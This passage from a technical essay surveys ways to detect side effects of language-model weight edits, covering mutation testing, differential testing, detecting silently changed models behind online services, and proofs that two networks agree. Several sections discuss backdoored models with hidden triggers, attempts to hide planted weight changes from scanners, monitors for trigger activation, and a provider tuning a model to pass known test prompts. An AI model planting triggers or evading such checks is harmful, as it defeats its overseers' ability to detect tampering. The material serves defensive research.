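Suppose a developer makes 200 mutants with the same method as the real edit. The numbers here are invented. The probe finds a change in non-target behaviour in 180 of them and no change in the other 20. The reference check then gives these results:

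| Mutants | Failed the check | Passed the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed | 135 | 45 | 180 |
| No change found | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The mutation score is 135/180, or 75%. If the mutants are independent, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 180) = 0.032

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points on either side of the 75% score. This margin accounts for the limited number of mutants, but not for any systematic difference between mutants and real edits.

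The 75% score is the share of behaviour-changing mutants that the check caught, not the chance that an edit that passes is harmless. In this example, 180 of the 200 mutants had changed behaviour, and 45 of those were among the 65 that passed. If the real edit resembles the mutants, its chance of having a side effect is 90% before the check and 69% if it passes.

The result would be more reassuring if side effects were less common. Suppose only 100 of the 200 mutants had changed behaviour and the score was still 75%. Then 25 changed mutants and 100 unchanged ones would pass, so a pass would leave a 20% chance of a side effect. A report that gives a mutation score therefore also needs to give the share of mutants that changed behaviour.

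The survivors may also have something in common. If 30 of the 45 differed from the original only when a system prompt asked for code, the developer would know to run the reference prompts with such a system prompt. The developer couldn't find that gap from the average KL or the mutation score alone.

### Unrealistic mutants and gaps in the probe

The calculation of what a pass means depends on the mutants resembling the real edit. That resemblance is most plausible when a developer makes many edits with one method, because mutants that insert other facts are then edits of the same kind. It is less plausible for a single round of fine-tuning on unusual material, because the side effects may depend on the material's content.

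Matching layer, rank and size may not be enough. Ahmed and colleagues compared the weight changes that TensorMutation predicted with those that retraining produced. Across nine test models, how accurately it predicted the direction of the changes was almost uncorrelated with how well it reproduced their effect on behaviour (rank correlation −0.08). Within individual models, the correlation was typically positive but weak (median 0.24). Two weight changes can therefore be similar and still affect different inputs.

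A developer could add mutants with side effects researchers have already observed, such as models fine-tuned on known amounts of harmful advice. These should have a separate score. If the check catches 95% of random weight changes and 20% of models with known side effects, a combined figure would mostly depend on how many of each the developer included.

The mutation test also needs a probe that tests behaviour broadly, which the developer lacked to begin with. If such a probe exists, the developer should run it on the real edit. With 2,000 prompts, that takes 2,000 runs of the edited model, while running it on 200 mutants takes 400,000. The mutation test is worth running only if the developer will use the short reference check many times, for example to screen thousands of candidate edits by the same method.

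The probe can also miss changes that the reference set misses. Tanveer's altered Phi-2 showed its planted behaviour only when the prompt contained a trigger. If neither the probe nor the reference set contained the trigger, the developer would count that model among the mutants with no change and leave it out of the score. Leaving out changed models makes the score too high. In the hypothetical example, if all 20 mutants set aside had really changed, the score would be 135/200, or 67.5%, instead of 75%.

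Planted changes partly avoid this problem because the developer knows which prompt reveals the change and can confirm with that prompt alone that the mutant behaves differently. But a score based on planted changes covers only side effects that someone has thought of.

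## Searching for prompts on which the two models differ

A mutation test shows how many deliberate changes a prompt set misses, but someone still has to find prompts that would reveal the missed changes. Software engineers can generate such inputs automatically with a method called differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer company DIGITAL used it on compilers, which turn programmers' code into instructions a machine can run.

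A generator writes random programs, and several compilers process each one. If the results differ, or if one compiler crashes or never finishes, an engineer examines the case. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Most tests produce no disagreement and take only computer time, so a team can run millions and look only at the few disagreements.

### A reference check is differential testing without the search

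Like differential testing, a reference check runs two versions on the same inputs and looks for disagreements. McKeeman suggests using differential testing in a similar way when a new compiler replaces an old one, to flag every result that differs from the old compiler's, whether or not the new result is correct. But a reference check generates no new inputs, and it usually averages the disagreements instead of having someone examine them.

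McKeeman describes seven levels of quality for C compiler tests. Random characters seldom got past the compiler's first stage, which splits text into words and symbols. Higher levels used grammatical programs, then programs that would run, and finally programs that resembled real ones. Similarly, a random string of tokens mostly tests how a language model handles gibberish, while a plausible question about a fact related to the edit is more likely to expose a side effect that users would meet.

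Settings are inputs too, so a search over prompts could also vary the system prompt and the reasoning mode. Varying settings helped in compiler testing, where the first test with randomly generated command-line options exposed a compiler that could not process its own files.

When a test program produces a disagreement, software can shorten the program by removing one statement at a time, keeping each removal only if the disagreement remains. It stops when no more statements can be removed. Shortening a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines could take 10,000 compilations. A developer could shorten a 300-word prompt the same way, deleting one sentence at a time. If the two models still disagree when only a mention of the Louvre and a question about Obama remain, the cause is much easier to see.

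Developers at DIGITAL often disliked the results and objected that nobody would write such programs. McKeeman concedes that these complaints had substantial merit, because a stream of minor bug reports can take time away from customers' problems. Some disagreements between compilers weren't faults, since the C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler. This problem is worse for language models, whose answers can differ in wording and be equally good. A model's developer therefore has to decide which differences count before searching for them.

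### What guides the search

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought differential testing to neural networks. It starts with an input that several networks classify the same way, such as a photograph of a car, and calculates how each pixel affects the networks' outputs. It then adjusts the pixels to push one network's answer away from the others' and to activate neurons that earlier tests had not. Without the second goal, the search might keep finding the same fault in different forms.

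*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) searches for images that a classifier and a compressed copy of it classify differently. The two agree on almost every image, and the exceptions tend to be images for which the classifier's top two categories have nearly equal scores. The search makes random variations of an image, keeps those with the smallest gap between those two scores, and combines and varies them again.

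Text is harder to search because a word can't change slightly, as a pixel can. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares copies of a language model run at different numerical precisions, and reports that conventional random and genetic searches rarely found the kind of disagreement it studies.

A search can also start from a guess about what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses an AI agent to work out what a model was fine-tuned to do. The agent is instructed to form hypotheses, write a question that the original and fine-tuned models should answer very differently if a hypothesis is right, and ask both models. If the answers don't differ as expected, the agent can revise the hypothesis and try again. This makes the search adaptive, since earlier results influence later prompts.

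A developer who made the edit can use its topic, wording and format to form hypotheses about where the two models differ. The developer can also measure KL directly. For example, they could generate 20 variations of each prompt, keep the ones with the highest KL, and generate new variations of those. The search would have to exclude prompts about the edit's target, since the largest differences should be there.

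### Detecting changes in models behind a service

Much recent work on comparing language models is for users of a company's online service who want to know whether the company has changed the model. These users usually can't see the weights.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. They collect answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the service, and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their preferred measure counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from one and an answer from the other match at only 10. Before scaling, the measure is

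12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4

If the models are the same, the test statistic has an expected value of zero. The tester can find out how large a value chance alone could produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the statistic each time.

The main experiments used 25 random 100-character passages from Wikipedia in five languages as prompts, and the model had to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each model and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a change) was 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

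Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. The choice of prompts affected the result. One company's version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming problems and general instructions. Those two tests also used longer answers, so the topic may not be the only reason the results differed.

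Matching tokens by position can miss changes entirely. Suppose the original model answers a two-part question with "yes, yes" or "no, no", each half the time, and the changed model answers "yes, no" or "no, yes", also each half the time. Two answers from the same model match at one position on average, and so do two answers from different models. The measure is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, even though the models never give the same answer.

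Later methods need far fewer tokens. Chauvin and colleagues first used the probabilities that some services return with each token. Their test sends the letter "x" ten times to each version of the model and compares the average log probabilities of the first output token. On TinyChange, their collection of slightly altered models, this test distinguished altered copies from originals with an AUC of 0.915 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Testing a service every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 instead of $146. But only 23% of the services they could reach returned these probabilities.

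In February 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a method called B3IT that needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts on which two or more possible first tokens are tied for the highest score:

1. Send very short random prompts to the model, three times each, with the temperature as low as possible. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at zero it should always pick the top one.
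2. Keep the prompts that produce more than one first token. The most likely reason is a tie, which tiny numerical differences between runs can settle either way.
3. Record 50 answers to each of five such prompts.
4. To check for a change later, ask each of the five prompts three more times and compare the answers with the record.

Each check therefore needs only 15 one-token answers. On a larger version of TinyChange, with nine original models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only output tokens reached 0.61 at that cost, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Even when the only change was one step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

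Chauvin and colleagues also found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of the 131 commercial services they surveyed. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and identified lasting changes in eight. One company's public log directly confirmed one of these changes, with an entry showing that the company had redirected requests for one model to another.

### Why near-ties react to almost any change

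Near-ties magnify small changes to the weights, and a low temperature makes the effect much larger. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by *d*, the probability of the leading one at temperature *T* is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an edit opens a gap of 0.01 between their logits. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few answers can reveal the change.

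Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If a tie is unchanged, three answers will all match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is (1/4)^5, about one in 1,000.

This sensitivity helps detect a change but is little help in judging how much the change matters. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt becomes more and more sensitive to weight changes in almost every direction. A harmful change and a harmless one can therefore break the same tie. The prompt may also be a meaningless fragment, and the only visible effect may be that the model now always begins its reply with "It" instead of sometimes beginning with "The".

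"Almost every direction" also allows exceptions that matter for weight edits. A random change to the weights has no chance of being one of these exceptions, but fact editors don't choose their changes at random. If an edit is orthogonal to every key that a tied prompt produces, it leaves the scores on that prompt unchanged, so the tie remains. The edit may still change answers to other prompts.

A list of near-ties isn't reusable across models either, so a developer would have to find new ones for each original model. A prompt that was tied in one service had 2.4 times the odds of being tied in another service running the same model, but only 1.07 times the odds in a service running a different model.

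### Whether the model changed, and which behaviours changed

Model equality testing and B3IT both test the hypothesis that two models are the same. A developer who has just edited the weights already knows that they differ and needs to find out which behaviours changed. Rejecting the hypothesis therefore adds nothing, and failing to reject it means that the test was too weak or used the wrong prompts.

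A detected difference may not come from the weights. Chauvin and colleagues also count changes in hardware and software, because these can affect users too. Such changes seem to be frequent. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names for two months. Each name, including those that refer to a fixed, dated version, returned between 37 and 223 different values of a field that is supposed to identify the system's configuration.

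These tests can still help if the developer runs them separately on different kinds of prompt. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. They detected the change more than half the time after as few as 42 training steps. They conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text, and suggest that this may matter for unlearning and model editing. A developer could run the same test on medical questions, Welsh conversations and requests for fiction, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. The results would show which kinds of prompt the models differ on, but not how they differ, such as whether the medical answers had become shorter or more dangerous.

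Some methods give a more specific description. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, score each text on features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, then test whether the scores have the same distribution in both sets of texts. A difference in sentiment is easier to interpret than a difference in matching tokens, but this approach can only detect changes in features chosen in advance. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses methods that look for patterns in two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations, without preselecting features, and evaluates the resulting descriptions on 500 other prompts. Pope and colleagues likewise confirm each proposed difference on prompts that weren't used to find it.

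### When the search finds nothing

If two models show no difference on a fixed list of prompts, that result applies only to those prompts and the settings used. The test is easy to repeat, but Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a company that knows an outside tester's prompts could tune a changed model to behave like the old one on them, and that no test using only those prompts would then detect the change.

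A clean result on random prompts supports a conclusion about other prompts from the same source. If 3,000 random prompts show no change, the zero-failure bound is 0.1%. In software testing, residual risk is the probability that the next test will reveal a bug (*Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis*, 2026). The equivalent risk for an edit is the probability that the next prompt will reveal a change, and 0.1% is an upper bound on it if that prompt is also random.

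An adaptive search gives no such bound. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) study this problem for programs that generate test inputs and build on the most promising ones. Because these programs build on earlier inputs, their chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. An engineer who uses a formula designed for random sampling may therefore stop the search orders of magnitude too early to reach the acceptable level of risk.

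Suppose an edit has changed a model's answers about Albanian politics. A search may try 5,000 prompts before it reaches one about Albania. A slightly raised KL on that prompt could then lead it to the changed answers within another 50 prompts. If the search had stopped at 5,000, the zero-failure formula would have given a bound of 0.06%, but that figure would be meaningless because the prompts weren't a random sample of anything the developer cares about.

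When an adaptive search finds no disagreements between two models, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search is. Xie and colleagues gave three search methods the same 100 starting images and two minutes per image to find disagreements between a small classifier and a copy with all its weights stored at half the precision. Their own method succeeded for all 100 images, DeepXplore for one, and TensorFuzz for none. Someone who had used only TensorFuzz might have concluded that the two versions were equivalent. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues designed for separately trained networks rather than near-identical copies.

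Developers can measure how good a search is by running it on mutants with known side effects. If it finds the side effect in 90 of 100 mutants within 10,000 prompts, finding nothing in the real edit after 10,000 prompts is fairly good evidence against side effects of that kind. If it finds the side effect in only five mutants, finding nothing in the real edit is only weak evidence. Even a search that does well on mutants could fail against an adversary, because Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem also covers adaptive searches.

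When a search finds no differences, others can judge that result only if the developer reports the number of prompts tried, the starting prompts, the rule for choosing new ones, the settings, and the reason for stopping. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the search covered 200 prompts or 20 million.

### When the search finds a difference

A powerful search will find some difference between almost any two versions of a model. Xie and colleagues converted three image classifiers to two mobile-phone formats without compressing them, which ideally would not have changed their behaviour. The search still found disagreements for 4% to 18% of the starting images in one format and 85% to 100% in the other. A developer should therefore also run the search on the original model and a re-saved copy of it, as a null test.

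Searching through many prompts also turns up differences due to chance. Suppose a model refuses certain borderline requests half the time, and an edit hasn't changed this. If the developer collects five answers to each request from each version, there is about a one in 1,000 chance that the original refuses all five times and the edited model never does. A search through 10,000 such requests would find about ten of these apparent reversals. Nearly all of them would disappear if the developer collected new answers to the same ten requests.

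Generating new answers to a prompt can confirm that the models differ on that prompt, but a claim about a whole kind of prompt has to be tested on new prompts. If the search finds a wrong answer about the Musée d'Orsay, the developer could write 100 other questions about museums in Paris, before looking at either model's answers to them, and count how many answers have changed.

The search can't show how often users will encounter the problem, because it looks for differences instead of sampling ordinary use. Suppose the edited model gets 40% of the new museum questions wrong where the original was right, and a sample of real traffic shows that one prompt in 10,000 is about museums in Paris. The edit would then spoil about 40 answers per million. A reference check on 1,000 random prompts would have a 96% chance of missing the problem.

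## What the weight difference itself can show

A developer who has edited a model has both sets of weights and can subtract the original from the edited ones to get the exact change, including any part whose effects no prompt has yet revealed. The search for affected prompts can therefore start from this difference instead of from guesses.

### Reading the difference

Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones shows which tensors changed. A tensor is a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix or the embedding table. A ROME edit should alter a single matrix, so if forty have changed, something went wrong, perhaps when the developer saved the model. The developer can also compare the size of the difference with that of earlier edits by the same method.

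Singular value decomposition then splits the difference in each matrix into rank-one parts:

Δ = Σ sᵢ vᵢ uᵢᵀ

Each *uᵢ* is an input direction of length 1, each *vᵢ* is an output direction of length 1, and *sᵢ* is the strength of that part. The number of non-zero strengths is the rank. For a key *k*, the layer's output moves by

Δk = Σ sᵢ (uᵢ · k) vᵢ

so the edit has a large effect on the layer only when the key lines up with a strong input direction.

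Developers can rank prompts by the length of Δ*k*. They can run a large collection of text through the original model, record the keys that enter the edited layer, and calculate this length at each position. Knowing only which matrices changed wouldn't allow this ranking, because nearly every prompt uses every matrix. Suppose the largest value on the reference prompts is 0.02, while some passages in the collection reach 3, and most of those passages mention French museums. The reference prompts then barely test the edit, and the developer can add prompts about French museums.

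The ranking is only a guide, because later layers may shrink the disturbance and, if the edit covers several layers, they may also receive altered keys. The developer still has to run both models on the selected passages.

### An outlier of 226 standard deviations

Tanveer examined the weights of the altered Phi-2, the model that passed the eight-prompt check despite its planted behaviour. Only 6,092 of its 2.78 billion weights had changed, all in two tensors, the input embedding table and the output table. The output table turns the model's final internal state into a score for each token.

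For each row of a changed tensor, Tanveer measured the size of the change and how many standard deviations it lay above the tensor's average. Rows more than 3 standard deviations above the average counted as outliers. The test flagged three rows in Phi-2, the highest at 226 standard deviations. Another test, which looks for differences concentrated in a few directions, flagged only one of the two tensors.

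A score of 226 mostly reflects how few rows changed. If only one of *N* rows changes, its score is √(*N* − 1), whatever the size of the change. Phi-2's tables have 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27, the figure Tanveer reports. A harmless adjustment to a single token's row would get the same score.

The scores also don't distinguish working alterations from failed ones. In Tanveer's other five comparisons, the top scores were 92 to 105 for the three models whose planted behaviour didn't work, and 28 and 42 for the two whose behaviour did. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary fine-tuning gave a top score of 14.1, and fine-tuning that planted a hidden behaviour gave 14.6. A developer who rejected every model with an outlier would reject both.

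The location of the change is more useful than the score. Each row of Phi-2's two changed tables belongs to one token, so the row numbers identify tokens to put in prompts or look for in answers. The changed embedding rows are especially informative because they are likely to include the trigger's tokens. Tanveer's procedure chose rows by their effect on the planted output, and an embedding row can affect that output only if its token is in the text.

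Tanveer also tried to plant behaviours while keeping the weight changes inconspicuous, for instance by holding every row's score just below 3. None of the nine completed attempts produced the planted output, although planting had worked in four of the five models without such limits. Hiding the weight changes seems to make planting harder, but nine failed attempts don't rule out success by a more capable attacker.

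### Scanning without the original weights

Tanveer's scanner can also run without the original weights. It gives the model rare and special tokens, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks the output for requests to run programs or to download or open files.

In a trial on 22 models, the scanner labelled four of the five altered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 unaltered models "suspicious" rather than "clean", because ordinary models react oddly to rare tokens too. A "suspicious" label therefore gives almost no information about whether someone has altered a model.

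The "backdoored" label was more informative. No clean model received it, and the scanner identified specific evidence, such as a token that made an altered Phi-4-mini write a request to open Notepad. But Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same models. Even if the 17 clean models had been a fresh random sample, finding no false alarms among them would only put an upper bound of 16% on the false-alarm rate.

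The trial didn't include the altered Phi-2, so that model's outlier score is not evidence about the scanner. The "backdoored" label also requires output that contains a request for action. Tanveer altered a copy of GPT-2 with a ROME-style edit, and the scanner labeled it only "suspicious" because the planted text contained no such request. The scanner would therefore be a poor test for the side effects of ordinary edits, such as wrong answers about museums.

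### Monitoring the directions of an edit

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weight difference to monitor a fine-tuned model in use. In every layer, they decompose the weight difference for each of two matrices that write to the model's internal state, and keep the 20 strongest directions from each. They then measure how closely the internal state at each token aligns with each direction.

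Ordinary conversations establish the highest and lowest normal value for every direction. If a later text goes outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags it and widens the range to include it. After *n* − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1 in *n* chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

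2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so 256,000 conversations would bring this limit down to 1%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with hidden triggers that switch off their safety training, and on models trained to suppress a topic. These are the results once the model had finished its reply:

| Type of model | Relevant texts flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
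|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger, eight of nine set-ups | 93–100% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Hidden trigger, remaining set-up | 67% | 0.2% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Trained to block harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

In the set-up with a 67% detection rate, the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think these words were too common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal range. With other trigger words, the monitor did much better.

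A monitor like this can produce a shortlist of conversations on which to compare the two models directly. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a trigger, and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Out of a million conversations, it would flag about 5,000 ordinary ones and, in most of the set-ups tested, very probably the one with the trigger. Running both models on 5,000 conversations is easy. A random sample of the same size would have only a 0.5% chance of including the trigger.

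The monitor can flag the trigger only if the trigger appears in the million conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method detects only behaviours present in the text it processes. A flag shows that a text engages something the training changed, but not whether the answer is worse.

They also looked for unknown effects of training by running a million conversations through three chat models and having a language model summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. Emoji featured in 2.3% of the directions for Qwen 2.5 7B, against 0.2% or less for OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 new prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

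The absence of a topic from these summaries is harder to interpret. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the summaries mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour much. The method may instead have missed a change.

### Proving that two networks agree

Monitoring still depends on the right text turning up. Formal equivalence checking instead tries to prove that two networks give nearly the same output on every input in some region, whether or not anyone has tested it. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, state the goal as

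|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X

where *f* and *f*′ are the two networks, *X* is the region and *ε* is the largest acceptable difference.

Calculating the range of each network's outputs and subtracting one range from the other can greatly overstate how much the networks differ, as Paulsen and colleagues show with a small example. Let *f*(*x*) = 2.1*x* and *f*′(*x*) = 2*x*, with *x* between −1 and 1. The outputs of *f* lie between −2.1 and 2.1 and those of *f*′ between −2 and 2, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1. But both functions receive the same *x*, so the true difference is never more than 0.1. ReluDiff proved in under a second that a network was equivalent to an identical copy of itself, which two existing tools that analyse single networks could not do.

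ReluDiff goes through both networks layer by layer and keeps track of the difference directly. Suppose a layer has weights *W* in the original and *W* + Δ in the edited network. If the original layer receives *x* and the edited one receives *x* + *d*, their outputs differ by

(W + Δ)(x + d) − Wx = Δx + (W + Δ)d

The first term is the difference the edit introduces at this layer, and the second is the difference carried over from earlier layers. If the networks are identical, both terms are zero at every layer.

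The analysis is harder between layers, where these networks replace negative numbers with zero. If a number could be either positive or negative within the region, the analysis may have to allow for both cases, which loosens the bound. ReluDiff then divides the region into smaller ones and tries again. It proved 745 of 842 properties of small networks, while no competing tool proved more than 413.

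A successor called NeuroDiff uses tighter approximations, and DiffRNN extends the approach to recurrent networks, as *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes. Teuber, Kern and colleagues improved the bounds again in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons, their tool proved 169 equivalences, compared with 121 for NeuroDiff.

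Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference didn't help to prove top-1 agreement, which near-ties can break. They therefore require the networks to agree only where the original is sufficiently confident, and they could prove this weaker property over larger regions. They also show that checking top-1 agreement is coNP-complete, as earlier researchers had shown for checking a limit on the output difference. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time on the hardest cases.

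### The gap between these networks and language models

The largest network with a proof of this kind by 2026 seems to be an image classifier in *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026). It has five layers of 2,048 neurons and roughly 23 million weights, about 350 times fewer than Llama-3-8B. The proof also covered a narrow region of inputs, in which only 30 pixels of an image could vary. NeuroDiff proved that the outputs of the network and a copy with 1% of its neurons removed differed by at most 0.015, as long as each of those pixels changed by no more than 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

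Li and colleagues extend the limit from 0.46 to 0.50 by requiring the outputs to match on only 99.99% of the region, assuming that the pixels vary independently. That gives up much of a proof's advantage over sampling, because if about 30,000 random inputs from the region showed no larger difference, the zero-failure bound would support a similar conclusion at 95% confidence.

Doing the same for a language model is hard because of its inputs as well as its size. A small region around an image contains similar images, but token embeddings are separate points, so a small region around a prompt's embeddings contains hardly any other prompts. A proof for that region would cover many inputs that no user could type and leave out a simple rewording of the prompt.

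Language models also use attention, which multiplies together quantities that all depend on the prompt. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies how far the output of one attention head, a single unit of this mechanism, can move when its inputs vary and its weights stay fixed. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens if all the inputs can vary over continuous ranges. It becomes tractable if the tester lists the permitted replacements for each token, and such lists suit text better than continuous ranges do.

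On the attention heads of GPT-2 small, Ataei's approximate method gave bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from a standard technique. The standard technique bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases, even when no single input could produce all of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) carries guarantees about attention through up to four layers, but only in a synthetic transformer, while Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. Neither method compares an edited model with its original.

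### Multiplying bounds through many layers

A cruder bound on the change in the model's final output is easy to calculate for a model of any size. It is the limit for a single edited layer (the size of the edit times the length of the key) multiplied by the most that each later layer can magnify a change.

The limit quickly becomes useless with depth. If each of 30 later layers can at most double a change, a change of 0.001 in the edited layer gives a limit of about a million at the output, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

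The true effect may be tiny, because the change that one layer magnifies most may not be one that the next layer magnifies. Suppose one layer doubles the first number in a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can at most double a change, so multiplying their maximum magnifications gives 4, but together they return every vector unchanged.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, constrained the weights of a 145-million-parameter transformer throughout training to limit this kind of bound. When the model matched an ordinary transformer's next-token accuracy (39.4%), its bound was still 10²⁶⁴, although its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. Keeping the bound below 10 cut accuracy to 21%. They note that there are tighter ways to combine the layers' bounds, but that standard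 self-attention has no finite bound over all possible inputs.

For a few edits, the weight difference gives a proof without any of these calculations. If an edit changes only the rows for three tokens in the input embedding table, and the model has a separate output table, the model's predictions stay exactly the same on every text without those tokens, including texts nobody has tested. Answers can differ only if the prompt contains one of the tokens or the model writes one. This proof doesn't apply to the altered Phi-2, because its output table also changed.
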